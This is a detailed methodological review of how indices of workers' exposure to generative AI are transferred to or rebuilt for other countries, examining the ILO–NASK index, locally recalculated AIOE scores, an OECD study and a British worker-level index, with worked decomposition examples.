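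About 60% of the relationship between analytical tasks and income comes from differences within occupations. Ghana's income per person is 8% of the American level, a difference of about 2.5 log points. Given these slopes, a country that poor would be about 1.2 units below the United States in analytical work, with 0.7 of that gap within occupations. An analyst who combined American task scores with that country's employment figures would miss the 0.7 units within occupations.

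The 60% figure is uncertain. The 2021 version by Caunedo and colleagues found the opposite balance for analytical tasks, with 0.13 coming from within occupations and 0.18 from the mix of jobs. The later version standardises the scores differently and excludes agriculture, which the earlier version does not mention doing. Both versions find less analytical work within the same occupations in poorer countries, but how much this difference matters relative to the mix of jobs seems to depend on how the researchers measure it.

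Caunedo and colleagues also found much closer agreement in how occupations rank. They averaged the task scores for the poorest and richest quarters of their countries, and the two rankings of occupations had a correlation above 0.95 for every type of task. This is compatible with the 0.4 to 0.5 from the other study, because they ranked only nine broad groups, averaged over many countries and, for the STEP countries, used scores predicted from computer use. The lower correlations come from finer groups in individual countries, which is closer to what someone needs when choosing occupations for a training programme.

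Differences in tasks can also distort comparisons within a country. The 2021 paper calculated how much more or less of each type of task women do than men, given the occupations they hold. The gap in analytical work changed systematically with national income when the paper used local task scores, but not when it used O\*NET scores. The same was true of every other type of task except routine cognitive. If the error in a score is larger for managers than for clerks, it does not cancel in a comparison of women with men, because they hold those jobs in different proportions.

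### From tasks to exposure

Neither of these studies measured exposure to generative AI. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek and colleagues compared task scores from 31 PIAAC countries and 15 STEP countries with the ILO–NASK index, which divides exposed occupations into four gradients. In gradient 1, average exposure is low and exposure varies a lot between tasks, while in gradient 4 nearly all tasks are highly exposed.

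The analysis used four task measures: computer use, routine manual work, non-routine analytical work and non-routine interpersonal work. At a given level of exposure, workers in high-income countries use computers more and do more analytical and interpersonal work, while those in middle-income countries do more routine manual work. Analytical work also increases from exposure gradient 1 to gradient 3 in high-income countries but changes less between gradients in middle-income countries, so a highly exposed job in a middle-income country is less likely to involve much analysis.

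Gmyrek and colleagues call analytical tasks the primary targets of generative AI and conclude that standard indices overstate exposure in developing countries. Their own results complicate this reasoning, because analytical work peaks around gradients 2 and 3 and is lower in gradient 4, where many of the jobs are clerical. An occupation can therefore involve little analysis and still be highly exposed. If a Ghanaian accountant does less analysis than a Spanish one, the Ghanaian's job might be less exposed, or it might just be more like a clerk's.

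The most detailed evidence comes from seven PIAAC countries with four-digit occupation codes: Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Gmyrek and colleagues kept only occupations with at least five observations in a country. The relationship between exposure and tasks had a similar shape in all seven countries. In the least exposed occupations, Polish workers used computers less than Belgian workers did, but the gap narrowed as exposure rose. Chilean workers did more interpersonal work at every level of exposure.

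The scores for these seven countries use workers' own answers to the task questions rather than predictions based on computer use. They give some support for using the Polish-based index in Spain or France. But all seven are high-income countries and six are in the European Union, so the scores provide little evidence about Ghana.

### How the adjusted country scores work

Gmyrek and colleagues then recalculated exposure for all 46 countries from the four task measures. They fitted this model to two-digit occupation groups in every country:

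> exposure score = f₁(computer use) + f₂(routine manual) + f₃(analytical) + f₄(interpersonal) + error

The model estimates each *f* from the data as a curve, so the effect of a task need not be linear. The score on the left is the index's original score, which does not reflect local tasks. The model's prediction for an occupation in a particular country is its adjusted score, and the employment-weighted average of these adjusted scores is the country's score.

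Adjusted exposure rises with national income much more consistently than unadjusted exposure does. Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka drop well down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore move up. The paper separately accounts for workers without internet access.

The scores for the STEP countries contain less information than four task measures suggest. For each type of task, the researchers estimated a straight-line relationship with computer use among PIAAC workers, then applied it to STEP workers:

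> predicted task score = α + β × computer use

In a STEP country, the routine manual, analytical and interpersonal scores are therefore all rescaled measures of computer use, so they add no information to the exposure model beyond the computer question. Two occupations with the same rate of computer use get the same adjusted score, even if one is all writing reports and the other is all entering stock numbers. The falls for Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka mostly show that fewer people there used computers in the same occupations, and are not separate evidence that they did less analysis.

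Lowering a score for low computer use makes sense if exposure is defined to include whether workers can use AI in practice, as well as AI's technical potential. The adjustment combines the two, so it cannot show how much of the fall in scores comes from differences in tasks.

### Using differences between occupations to compare countries

Another problem with the exposure model is that each occupation group has the same original score in Ghana as in Japan, so the data contain no examples of an occupation being more exposed in one country than in another. The model is fitted mainly to differences between occupations. For example, clerks use computers more than builders do and have higher exposure scores. Using the model to compare clerks in different countries assumes that the same relationship holds between them.

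An invented example shows what this does. Suppose that clerks have an original score of 0.60 everywhere and that the model reduces to:

> adjusted score = 0.35 + 0.10 × computer use

If clerks' computer use is 0.5 in a richer country and −0.5 in a poorer one, their adjusted scores are 0.40 and 0.30. Both are far below 0.60 because the model leaves out everything else that exposes clerical work to AI. Only the 0.10 gap reflects a difference between the countries, and its size comes largely from comparing clerks with cooks and builders.

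The true gap could be smaller or larger. Occupations that use computers heavily also tend to involve more reading, writing and education, so the 0.10 partly reflects those factors. Giving a clerk a computer, or taking it away, would not necessarily change the reading, writing or education involved in the job.

The model also cannot show whether exposure is too high overall. The errors in this kind of regression average zero, so the adjusted scores have essentially the same mean across the 46 countries as the original ones. If Ghana's score falls, other countries' scores have to rise. Japan's higher score therefore does not show that the original index underestimated Japan, and Ghana's lower score shows only that it should probably rank further below richer countries. Because the index describes Polish tasks, researchers could correct the levels by keeping Poland's scores fixed and measuring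 every other country's difference from Poland.

### How well the defences hold up

Gmyrek and colleagues anticipated several of these objections and rely on checks that Caunedo and colleagues ran on the prediction method in 2023. The most useful check compared the predicted task scores with STEP workers' actual answers and found strong correlations for every category except manual work with the hands. This supports the order of the scores but does not establish their level, because the predictions could all be too low and still correlate strongly with the answers.

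Caunedo and co-authors also let the link between computer use and tasks vary by occupation, and their results changed little. When they let it vary by national income, the differences were statistically significant for most types of task but barely affected the predictions. This is reassuring, but the estimates still came from PIAAC countries, and the poorest of these, Ecuador, had an income of 20% of the American level.

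A weaker defence is that predicted task scores have a similar relationship with income in STEP and PIAAC countries, even though income was not used in the prediction. This is mostly because computer use itself follows income closely, so any score calculated from it would too. The 2021 version also reported that adding the STEP countries changed the income trend for one type of task, non-routine analytical work.

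In the other study, Lewandowski and colleagues found that more computer use goes with less routine work mainly in sectors where over 40% of workers use computers. Below that level, the relationship is fairly flat. A straight line fitted to data from richer countries could therefore exaggerate how much tasks differ between a sector where 10% of workers use computers and one where 30% do.

The same study is the best independent support for the ILO paper's conclusion, because it used STEP workers' own answers about their tasks. It confirms that managers, professionals and technicians do more routine work in poorer countries, but it does not confirm a similar pattern for clerks. A general reduction in exposure scores for poorer countries is therefore better supported for professional work than for clerical work. Gmyrek and colleagues also cite a later study by Lewandowski's team, which rebuilt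 the AIOE with local task data for 108 countries and likewise found that task differences matter for exposure.

The adjustment is probably too large because some of the surveys are old. Ghana's and Sri Lanka's STEP data date from 2012–13, while Singapore's PIAAC data date from 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge that computer use rose and routine manual work fell between survey waves, and that the gaps between income groups partly reflect survey dates and design. They argue that the gaps are persistent enough to suggest real differences in work, which is plausible given the results from workers' own answers. But part of the measured difference between a Ghanaian and a Singaporean office reflects ten years of computerisation. The computer question may also be a poor measure of who can use AI today, since a trader in Accra who consults a chatbot on a phone could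 truthfully answer that they do not use a computer at work.

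## Recalculating exposure with each country's own task data

Researchers can also recalculate an American index using local workers' accounts of their tasks instead of O\*NET's occupation descriptions. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) did this for the AIOE in *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*. They calculated scores for workers in 53 countries from survey answers, then predicted scores for another 55 countries from national statistics. Their later version for the Asian Development Bank, *Workers’ Exposure to Artificial Intelligence Across Development Stages* (2026), has the same main results.

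Recalculating exposure with a country's own task data tests the AIOE's national levels directly, because the local score can be compared with the US-based one. The local scores confirm that poorer countries are less exposed than the US-based AIOE suggests, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from tasks.

### From survey answers to abilities

Lewandowski and co-authors kept the AIOE's exposure score for each ability but replaced O\*NET's ratings of how much each occupation uses that ability with estimates from PIAAC. PIAAC does not ask workers about abilities such as oral comprehension, so they inferred how much workers use them from 18 questions about tasks, including how often people email, fill in forms, give presentations and plan their own activities.

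They estimated the link between tasks and abilities using American workers, because the United States has both PIAAC answers and O\*NET ratings. For each ability, they fitted this equation:

> O\*NET rating of the ability in the worker's occupation = Σ (coefficient × worker's answer) + error

The rating is importance multiplied by prevalence, and it is the same for every American in a two-digit ISCO-08 group. Each answer has its own coefficient, except the lowest, usually "never", which counts as zero. Lewandowski and colleagues used three to eight questions per ability, choosing those that tracked it best without overlapping too much. They dropped abilities that were below the median both in AI exposure and in how well the questions reproduced them, which left 35 of the 52. An American AIOE built from those 35 has a correlation of 0.98 with the full version, so little was lost.

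They then applied the American coefficients to workers everywhere:

> worker's exposure = Σ over 35 abilities (AI exposure of the ability × predicted rating) ÷ number of relevant abilities in the occupation

For oral comprehension, the three questions concern email, presentations and planning one's own activities. A worker who emails and plans every day but never gives presentations gets 0.183 + 0.260 = 0.443. One who emails and plans less than once a month, and also never presents, gets 0.174 + 0.269 = 0.443. A worker who never does any of the three gets zero because the equation has no constant term, even though waiters and builders who do none of them still have to understand speech. For this ability, the score depends much more on whether people ever do these things than on how often, so it may exaggerate the difference between a country where many workers answer "never" and one where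 few do.

The last step also differs, because the AIOE divides by the total weight of an occupation's abilities, so halving every weight leaves the score unchanged. The survey version instead divides by a count of abilities, so halving every predicted rating halves the score. Workers who report doing less of every listed activity therefore appear less exposed, even if the balance between their activities is the same as in the United States.

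Across two-digit occupations in the United States, the new scores correlate at 0.91 with the AIOE and 0.92 with the Eloundou measure, so 18 survey questions can largely reproduce the American ranking. This is not evidence that the coefficients work elsewhere, because Lewandowski and colleagues fitted them to the American data they are reproducing. In another country, emailing might be a weaker sign that a job requires reading and writing, for instance because shopkeepers there message suppliers on their phones.

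A second check is more useful for judging transfer because it comes close to isolating the effect of local answers. Lewandowski and colleagues repeated a test from their 2022 study of routine work, giving workers in every country the scores calculated from American PIAAC answers. The national averages were close to those from the original AIOE, so the results based on each country's own answers must differ because of those answers, not because survey questions replaced O\*NET.

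The recalculation is less straightforward for the 12 countries whose data come from STEP. Because STEP's questions differ, Lewandowski and colleagues estimated a second set of coefficients for those countries and for China. STEP has no questions about planning activities or organising time, which carry a lot of weight in the PIAAC version. Never using email, compared with using it daily, lowers the predicted rating for oral comprehension by about 0.18 in the PIAAC version but by only 0.04 in the STEP version.

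Lewandowski and colleagues measured how much the questionnaire matters by recalculating the scores with only the questions and answer options available in STEP. The resulting country averages had a rank correlation of just 0.69 with the main ones. They also used the STEP surveys of Sri Lanka and Viet Nam, which the 2022 study left out because of weaknesses in the data. The new scores are therefore better evidence about poorer countries as a group than about the position of any one of them.

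### How much lower exposure is in poorer countries

Average exposure in the least developed countries in the sample is about 0.5 US standard deviations below the American average with the original AIOE, and about 0.8 below with local task data. This suggests that the original AIOE captures roughly five-eighths of the gap, though the comparison is approximate because each measure uses its own American standard deviation as the unit.

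Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that earlier global studies by the ILO and the International Monetary Fund overestimated exposure in low- and middle-income countries. An overestimate is credible, since the 2022 study of routine work also found that office jobs differ between richer and poorer countries, but its size is less certain because the questionnaires differ.

The error also varies by occupation. Exposure rises clearly with national income among managers, professionals and technicians. Among clerical, service and sales workers, it is fairly flat across most income levels, then rises sharply in the richest countries, particularly in Scandinavia. The rise is gentler for craft workers and machine operators, and there is no consistent pattern for workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners. A uniform discount for poorer countries would therefore be too small for managers and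 too large for cleaners.

The broad ranking of occupations stays the same after these adjustments. Clerical workers have the highest average exposure in every income group, while craft workers, machine operators and elementary workers are below the American average everywhere. Someone using the AIOE to decide whether a training programme should start with office or manual workers would probably make the same choice with local data. The choice between clerks and professionals depends more on local data, because professionals' scores fall much more in poorer countries.

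An earlier OECD study also supports transferring the ranking, at least between richer countries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, Georgieff and Hyee (2022) used country-specific task data to rebuild an earlier version of the Felten index for 23 OECD countries. Their work preceded the larger study by Lewandowski and colleagues, who describe theirs as, to their knowledge, the first to use such data for an internationally comparable measure of this kind.

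Georgieff and Hyee calculated exposure without regression. They took 33 tasks from PIAAC and decided by hand whether each ability was indispensable to each task. They then measured how often workers in each occupation and country did those tasks. They scaled the results so that the lowest score across all occupations and countries was 0 and the highest was 1.

Average exposure ranged from 0.52 in Lithuania to 0.72 in Finland across countries, and from 0.26 for cleaners and helpers to 0.87 for business professionals across occupations. Even the most exposed cleaners, in Finland, scored only about half as high as the least exposed business professionals, in Lithuania. A ranking exported from the United States would have put these two occupations in the right order in all 23 countries.

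The two studies differ on which occupations' exposure varies most between countries. Georgieff and Hyee found that food preparation assistants were more than twice as exposed in Finland as in Lithuania, while business professionals were only 12% more exposed. They suggest that Finnish cleaners, for example, use more sophisticated equipment and protocols and so rely more on cognitive abilities. But their measure is weak for manual jobs, because only two of the 33 tasks are non-cognitive and the 17 abilities they could not link to any task are all physical, psychomotor or sensory. The later study covers a wider range of countries, so it is a better guide to professional work in poorer economies, but neither study settles how well American scores describe manual work abroad.

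### Splitting the gap into three parts

Lewandowski and colleagues report that differences in tasks within occupations explain 78% of the variation in exposure between countries. This could mean that an exported index misses nearly four-fifths of what matters, depending on what the percentage measures.

The earlier split of the gap into two parts weighted task differences by local employment shares. Writing each local share as the US share plus a difference breaks that second part in two, which leaves three terms:

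> composition = Σ (local share − US share) × US score
>
> within-occupation = Σ US share × (local score − US score)
>
> interaction = Σ (local share − US share) × (local score − US score)

In a simple example, office jobs make up 50% of US employment and have a score of 1.0. Abroad, they make up 20% of employment and have a true score of 0.6. All other jobs are manual and score 0 in both countries. The US average is 0.50, the transferred score abroad is 0.20 and the true score abroad is 0.12, so the true gap between the countries is −0.38:

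| Term | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | (0.20 − 0.50) × 1.0 | −0.30 |
| Within-occupation | 0.50 × (0.6 − 1.0) | −0.20 |
| Interaction | (0.20 − 0.50) × (0.6 − 1.0) | +0.12 |
| Total | 0.12 − 0.50 | −0.38 |

The within-occupation term is −0.20, but the transfer error is only 0.08. The term weights the difference in office workers' exposure by their share of the American workforce, which is half, while only a fifth of workers abroad have office jobs. The interaction term corrects for this, so the transfer error is the sum of the within-occupation and interaction terms with the sign reversed.

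Lewandowski and colleagues do not print the weights they used, but the sign of their interaction term suggests that they used American ones, as in this example. In their results, within-occupation differences account for 78% of the variance, composition for 31% and interaction for −9%. They explain the negative share by noting that managerial, professional and technical jobs in less developed countries tend to have both lower exposure and lower employment shares than in the United States. With American weights, this pattern makes the interaction term positive in countries whose total gap is negative, so its share is negative. With local weights, the term would have the same sign as the gap, and its share would be positive.

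The introduction to the same paper gives 78% for tasks and 22% for composition. The 22% is what remains if the −9% is added to the 31%. For judging an exported index, the interaction should be added to the within-occupation part instead:

| Treatment of the interaction | Example: composition | Example: within | Lewandowski and colleagues: composition | Lewandowski and colleagues: within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
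| Separate | 79% | 53% | 31% | 78% |
| Added to composition | 47% | 53% | 22% | 78% |
| Added to within-occupation | 79% | 21% | 31% | 69% |

The last row separates the part of the difference that an exported index captures from the part it misses. In the example, the missing part is 21% of the gap, although the within-occupation term alone is 53%. For the 53 countries, the missing part falls from 78% to 69% of the variance, which is still a majority. This share measures how closely the missing part moves with total exposure across all the countries. It does not mean that exported scores are wrong by 69%, or that they miss 69% of the gap between poor and rich countries. Countries with similar occupations can differ in how their workers answer, which raises the within-occupation share without affecting the average gap between rich and poor. For the poorest countries, the move from 0.5 to 0.8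 is a more useful guide to the error.

The within-occupation share is probably too high, for two reasons. First, the data group occupations broadly, at two digits for most countries and at one digit for Austria, Canada, Estonia, Finland and the Philippines. If two countries have different mixes of jobs within one of these groups, the calculation treats the difference as one of tasks, although a more detailed exported index would capture it as a difference in occupational composition. Second, sampling error and national habits in answering surveys affect the local scores, which adds to the within-occupation share.

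Third, the sample again leaves out skilled agricultural workers, which removes one of the largest differences in employment between rich and poor countries. Suppose the foreign workforce in the example is only half the true total, and the other half are farmers with a score of 0 in both countries. Office jobs are then 10% of employment, the transferred score is 0.10 and the true score is 0.06. The transfer error falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and its share of the gap falls from 21% to 9%. If American scores are also inaccurate for foreign farm work, the error could be much larger.

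The estimate also changed between versions of the paper. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development* (2025), the March version, covered 103 countries and attributed about 47% of cross-country variation to task content, according to its abstract. The October version puts the share at 78% and does not explain the increase. A different treatment of the interaction could change the share, as the example shows, but so could changes to the data or the exposure measure. The finding that local tasks widen the gap between rich and poor countries appears in both versions and is much more secure than any particular percentage.

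### Computer use, education and exposure

Lewandowski and colleagues examined which characteristics go with higher exposure, using data on about 200,000 workers. The strongest national factor was the share of workers in a country's sector who use computers. Exposure rises faster when that share is already high. Within the same two-digit occupation, their coefficients imply that exposure is about 0.04 higher in a sector where 30% of workers use computers than in one where 10% do, and about 0.17 higher at 80% than at 60%.

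Scores also vary with education and literacy. University-educated workers score 0.40 higher than workers in the same occupation group who have only primary education. Workers at the highest literacy levels score 0.13 higher than those at level 2, just below the middle of the scale. An exported index gives all these workers the same score.

Local data also change the comparison between women and men. When Lewandowski and colleagues hold education, literacy, age and sector fixed, women score 0.11 higher than men overall, but 0.13 lower than men in the same two-digit occupation group. Women are therefore more exposed because of the occupations they hold, even though they report less exposed work than men within those occupations. An exported index captures only the differences between occupations, so it probably overstates the gap between women and men.

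To explain differences between countries, Lewandowski and colleagues calculated how much each factor contributed to the variation in average exposure. The results depend partly on which indicator of national development the model includes:

| Factor | Share of variance, model with GDP per person | Share of variance, model with Human Capital Index |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use by sector | 41.0% | 24.0% |
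| Workers' education, literacy, age and sex | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Mix of occupations | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| National development indicator | 0.8% | 15.8% |
| Firm characteristics | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Time trend | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Total explained | 84.5% | 85.7% |

The Human Capital Index is a World Bank measure that combines health and schooling. Across all seven indicators that Lewandowski and colleagues tried, computer use accounts for 24% to 45% of the variance. Rich countries tend to have more computers, better schools and healthier populations, so a statistical model cannot separate these factors cleanly. Lewandowski and colleagues say that their results do not show causes.

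The result for computer use is also partly circular. The question about email helps determine 31 of the 35 abilities in the PIAAC version, and the exposure score also uses questions about spreadsheets and programming. Workers who use computers therefore get different scores by construction, and the share of workers using computers is then used to explain those scores. Rebuilding the index without these three questions would be a useful check. If computer use still explained a similar share of the variance, that would be stronger evidence that it changes the rest of the job too.

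For these reasons, a government cannot use the 24–45% range to predict how much exposure would rise if it bought more computers. The range does suggest that an analyst applying American scores to another country should first check computer use there, especially in the sectors that employ most of its office workers.

### Changes between survey rounds

Thirteen high-income countries have comparable data from both rounds of PIAAC. Most took part in the first round in 2011–12, and all took part in the second in 2022–23. Average exposure rose between the rounds in every country except Hungary. These calculations hold each ability's exposure to AI fixed, so the increase reflects changes in workers' reported tasks and occupations, not improvements in AI.

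Most of the change occurred within occupations. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the largest part to greater computer use, and about half as much to a general upward trend that their other variables do not explain. Changes in the mix of occupations contributed little, and visibly only in Italy and Spain. An index that keeps the same occupation scores for a decade would therefore have missed most of the increase, even in a country where those scores were accurate at the start.

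Hungary's result may partly reflect the shorter time between its surveys. Its first was in 2017–18, so its workers had about five years to change what they did, compared with about 11 in most of the other countries.

Exposure tended to rise more in countries where it started lower (the correlation between initial level and later change was −0.44). Lewandowski and colleagues interpret this as convergence. It could be partly a statistical effect, because a country whose first score was too low by chance will usually show a larger increase when surveyed again. Thirteen countries are too few to distinguish well between the two explanations, and none of them is a poor country that might be catching up.

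The increase also gives a rough idea of how much the age of the STEP surveys matters, a concern that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues share. The effect is probably modest. With computer use and other factors held fixed, the trend between rounds is only about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with a gap of 0.8 between the poorest countries and the United States. Computer use has probably risen in the poorer countries since their surveys, but the curved relationship between computer use and exposure implies that increases from a low level would add little to exposure.

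### Countries without task surveys

For the 55 countries without a survey, Lewandowski and colleagues predicted exposure from national indicators such as GDP per person, urbanisation, university enrolment and internet use. They fitted a separate model for each one-digit occupation group. To choose the indicators, they repeatedly left out one country, predicted its exposure from the others and kept the models that performed best.

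The models fit some occupations much better than others. They explain 84% of the variation between countries for managers and 76% for professionals, but 57% for clerical workers, 39% for service and sales workers and 25% for elementary workers. The predictions are therefore most informative for the jobs where American scores need the most correction. They give only a rough idea of the local score for a country with many shop assistants and labourers.

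Predictions also pass on any faults in the survey-based scores. Carbonero and colleagues had already criticised similar regression methods for transferring American scores, because predictions vary less than the original data and the surveys usually identify occupations at only two digits. For the 55 additional countries, Lewandowski and colleagues predict twice, first abilities from survey answers and then exposure from national indicators. If a country's work is unusual for its income and infrastructure, its predicted exposure will be pulled towards what is typical of similar countries.

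Lewandowski and colleagues predicted the scores for India, Brazil, Pakistan and Bangladesh, so predictions strongly influence the global results. They combined the scores with employment data for 94 countries and divided workers into quarters by exposure. High-income countries have 25.9% of employment but 59.1% of the most exposed quarter. Low- and lower-middle-income countries have 40.2% of employment, 16.7% of the most exposed quarter and 61.8% of the least exposed. Moderate prediction errors probably would not reverse differences this large, but the precise shares depend heavily on India, for which the study has no survey of workers' tasks.

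Lewandowski and colleagues made no predictions for countries poorer than Kenya, the poorest country in their surveys, where GDP per person averaged $2,687 in 2011–2016 after adjusting for prices. This limit was sensible because their data do not show whether the same relationships hold at lower incomes. As a result, countries such as Mozambique and Burundi have no locally adjusted score. Exported scores are available for some of these countries, but the surveys cannot be used to measure their error.

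## Indices built from task lists outside the United States

The recalculated AIOE uses workers' answers from many countries, but American data still determine how those answers translate into abilities. Other researchers have replaced O\*NET with a different description of work. The available lists differ in length, in whose work they describe and in what they record about how much each item matters:

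| List | Whose work it describes | Items | How much each item matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| O\*NET | American | 18,796 tasks | Importance and frequency ratings |
| Poland's national classification | Polish | 29,753 tasks | Not recorded |
| ISCO-08 | No particular country | 3,265 tasks | Not recorded |
| ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills and occupations | European | 8,229 essential skills | Only that the skill is essential |
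| British Skills and Employment Survey | British | 44 activities | Each worker's own rating |

### From Polish tasks to global scores

The ILO–NASK index starts from Poland's classification, which has 2,541 occupations. Each one belongs to an ISCO-08 unit group, so the index needs no crosswalk. Gmyrek and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. Three language models scored every Polish task from 0 (AI cannot automate it) to 1 (AI can do all of it without a person). The models disagreed too much for the researchers to know which one to follow.
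2. The researchers drew a representative sample of 2,861 tasks and surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland, who each rated 35 tasks from their own one-digit occupation group. After removing unusable answers, they had 52,558 ratings from 1,535 people.
3. Experts from the ILO, the Polish research institute NASK and Poland's labour ministry reviewed 608 of these tasks and changed the scores they disagreed with.
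4. Two language models compared the workers' and experts' scores for each of the 608 tasks and proposed a final score. The two models' proposals had a correlation of 0.96, and the researchers averaged them. They then adjusted the other 2,253 tasks to fit similar tasks that the experts had reviewed.
5. A language model used these results as examples to score the 3,265 tasks in ISCO-08's own descriptions. For each new task, it saw the 50 highest-scoring Polish tasks, the 50 lowest-scoring and the 30 most similar. The researchers then checked by hand the 364 tasks whose scores had changed most since the ILO's 2023 index.

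The published global scores are therefore ratings of ISCO-08's short international descriptions, and the Polish tasks were used only to teach the model how to score. Polish workers influenced how exposed a task such as bookkeeping appears, but the list of an accountant's tasks comes from ISCO-08. This makes Poland a less exact reference point for correcting the index's levels than the usual description "Polish-based" suggests.

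The workers' influence was also limited. The experts overruled them on much manual work, cutting the score for one welding task from 0.43 to a final 0.05. The experts also raised some scores, such as the one for estimating a household budget, from 0.37 to 0.64. Half of the workers had never used generative AI, and for 91.5% of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs.

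### How the six categories work

Gmyrek and colleagues sort occupations using the mean of their task scores (μ) and the standard deviation (σ), which measures how much the scores vary between tasks:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | μ of at least 0.6, and μ − σ of at least 0.5 |
| Gradient 3 | μ from 0.5 to just under 0.6 |
| Gradient 2 | μ from 0.4 to just under 0.5, and μ + σ of at least 0.5 |
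| Gradient 1 | μ below 0.4, and μ + σ of at least 0.5 |
| Minimal exposure | μ below 0.5, and μ + σ above 0.4 but too low for gradients 1 and 2 |
| Not exposed | All other occupations |

The spread matters because an occupation with a low average can still include a few tasks that AI does well. But ISCO-08 lists fewer than eight tasks per unit group on average, so a single task can decide the category. An occupation with seven tasks that score 0.30 and one that scores 0.70 has minimal exposure. If the eighth task scores 0.80 instead, the occupation moves to gradient 1 and counts as exposed. In a country where workers never do that task, the occupation is not exposed at all.

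The index also weights all tasks equally, because neither ISCO-08 nor the Polish classification records their importance or frequency. It would give the same score to a shop manager who spends all day on accounts and one who spends an hour a month on them. O\*NET does record how American managers divide their work, but that is useful abroad only if managers there divide it similarly.

### Whether the index suits poor countries better

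Gmyrek and colleagues place Poland between the richest countries and the emerging economies. They treat it as an upper limit for automation potential because digital equipment is common there and internet access is higher than in Japan or France. Polish office work is therefore a doubtful model for office work in Ghana.

Their best evidence on transfer is a comparison of two task lists rated by almost the same method. They scored all 29,753 Polish tasks, averaged the scores within each unit group and compared the averages with the scores from ISCO-08's tasks. The correlation was 0.92, so replacing about eight general tasks per group with about 70 Polish ones leaves the ranking of occupations largely unchanged. However, the comparison does not cover poorer countries, and the correlation could be high even if one list gave higher scores throughout.

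The index's clearest advantage in poor countries is in farming. The Polish classification has 684 tasks for skilled agricultural, forestry and fishery workers, while O\*NET has 193. ISCO-08 also describes subsistence farmers separately, whereas the American crosswalk generally treats them like market farmers. The advantage comes from ISCO-08 rather than the Polish classification, since Polish farm tasks may be no closer than American ones to farm work in Mozambique.

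The case is weaker for office work. The ILO's later comparison with worker surveys found that people in poorer countries do less analytical work at the same ILO–NASK score, so the index has the same kind of error as American scores. A direct test would compare Ghanaian workers' survey answers with those of Polish and American workers in the same occupations. If the Polish answers were consistently closer to the Ghanaian ones, that would be a good reason to prefer a Polish list. For now, the index is preferable in poor countries mainly because it avoids the crosswalk and covers farming better.

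### A British index for individual workers

The British index scores each worker separately, so two people with the same job title can have different exposure. Its newest version (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026, *Nine Raters, One Index*) uses the 2023–24 Skills and Employment Survey, in which 5,784 workers rated the importance of up to 44 activities, such as writing long documents, selling, coaching staff and carrying heavy objects.

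Nine language models from three companies rated each activity separately for 25 broad occupation groups, because "problem-solving" means different things in software development and in plumbing. They estimated the probability that AI would cut the time an activity takes by at least a quarter, a lower bar than the half in the Eloundou measure. Activities that need extra software or image recognition receive half credit. A worker's score is then:

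> worker's exposure = Σ (rating of the activity × its importance to the worker) ÷ Σ importance

Two hypothetical sales workers both write reports (rated 0.6), sell in person (0.3) and move stock (0). One gives these activities importance weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, and scores 0.50. The other gives them weights of 0.25, 1 and 0.75, and scores 0.23. An index based on occupation codes would give both workers the same score.

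The choice of language model has little effect on the ranking of jobs but a very large effect on the level of exposure. Rankings from any two of the nine models correlate at between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranges from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. When Henseke and colleagues raised the time threshold from a quarter to a half, the share above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, while the order of workers barely changed. A difference between a British figure from one model and a Polish figure from another would therefore reflect the choice of model more than the countries themselves. Henseke and colleagues avoid this problem by using only each worker's rank in their analyses, but this means they cannot estimate a national level of exposure.

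### How well the British scores predict AI use

The same survey asks workers whether they use AI software. In a randomly chosen pair of one user and one non-user, the user scores higher on the British index about 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The link also holds within broad occupational classes. An increase in exposure of one interquartile range, which spans roughly the middle half of workers, goes with a 23-percentage-point higher probability of using AI software. Exposure has no clear link with automated machinery, as one would expect from an index of exposure to language models. The 23 points fall to 15 when Henseke and colleagues control for either workers' use of other digital tools or nine older exposure measures, among them the AIOE and two versions of the Eloundou measure. The older measures therefore do not account for about two-thirds of the link, probably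 in part because they give everyone in an occupation the same score.

AI use also grew mainly in exposed jobs. Among the most exposed fifth of workers, predicted use rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in the first half of 2024. Among the least exposed fifth, it was 9% and then 7%.

Workers' reports are an imperfect check on the ratings because public discussion of AI could influence both. If people often hear that AI helps with problem-solving, language models may rate that activity highly, and workers may be more likely to describe their problem-solving software as AI. For evidence that does not depend on workers' reports, Henseke and colleagues matched 630 groups of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to the 44 activities. Within occupations, activities with higher ratings accounted for more of the conversations, whichever of the nine models supplied the ratings.

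The survey's coverage is a bigger limitation, since the 44 activities account for only about a third of working hours. The index assumes the rest of the job is about as exposed as the part the survey covers. Treating all the uncovered time as unexposed reduces the 72% to 66%, and treating it as fully exposed reduces it to 52%. The original assumption predicts best, but it may still be inaccurate for some occupations.

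Tests against pay and job adverts are much less conclusive. Under all nine models' scores, pay in more exposed occupations has fallen since 2022 relative to pay in less exposed ones, but the gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT. Adverts for exposed occupations also fell, but when Henseke and colleagues accounted for how easily people can do each job from home, the relationship between exposure and adverts was significantly positive under seven of the nine models' scores and had a small negative value under the other two. The index is therefore better supported as a predictor of who uses AI than of what happens to their jobs.

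### Differences within British occupations

Although the index scores workers individually, most differences between groups of workers come from their occupations. Graduates are 25 percentile points more exposed than people whose education ended at secondary level, but the gap is under 3 points within the same three-digit occupation. Between 2017 and 2023–24, average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points, almost entirely because more people worked in exposed occupations.

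This conflicts with the study of 13 countries by Lewandowski and colleagues, in which most of the increase occurred within occupations. Differences in period and country may explain part of the conflict, but the formulas probably matter too. The British index divides by the total importance of a worker's activities, so a worker who does more of everything keeps the same score, whereas in the other study the score rises. The other study's scores also rely heavily on a question about email, while none of the 44 British activities is using a computer. If an office becomes more computerised but its staff still read, write and advise in the same proportions, only the other study's exposure scores will rise.

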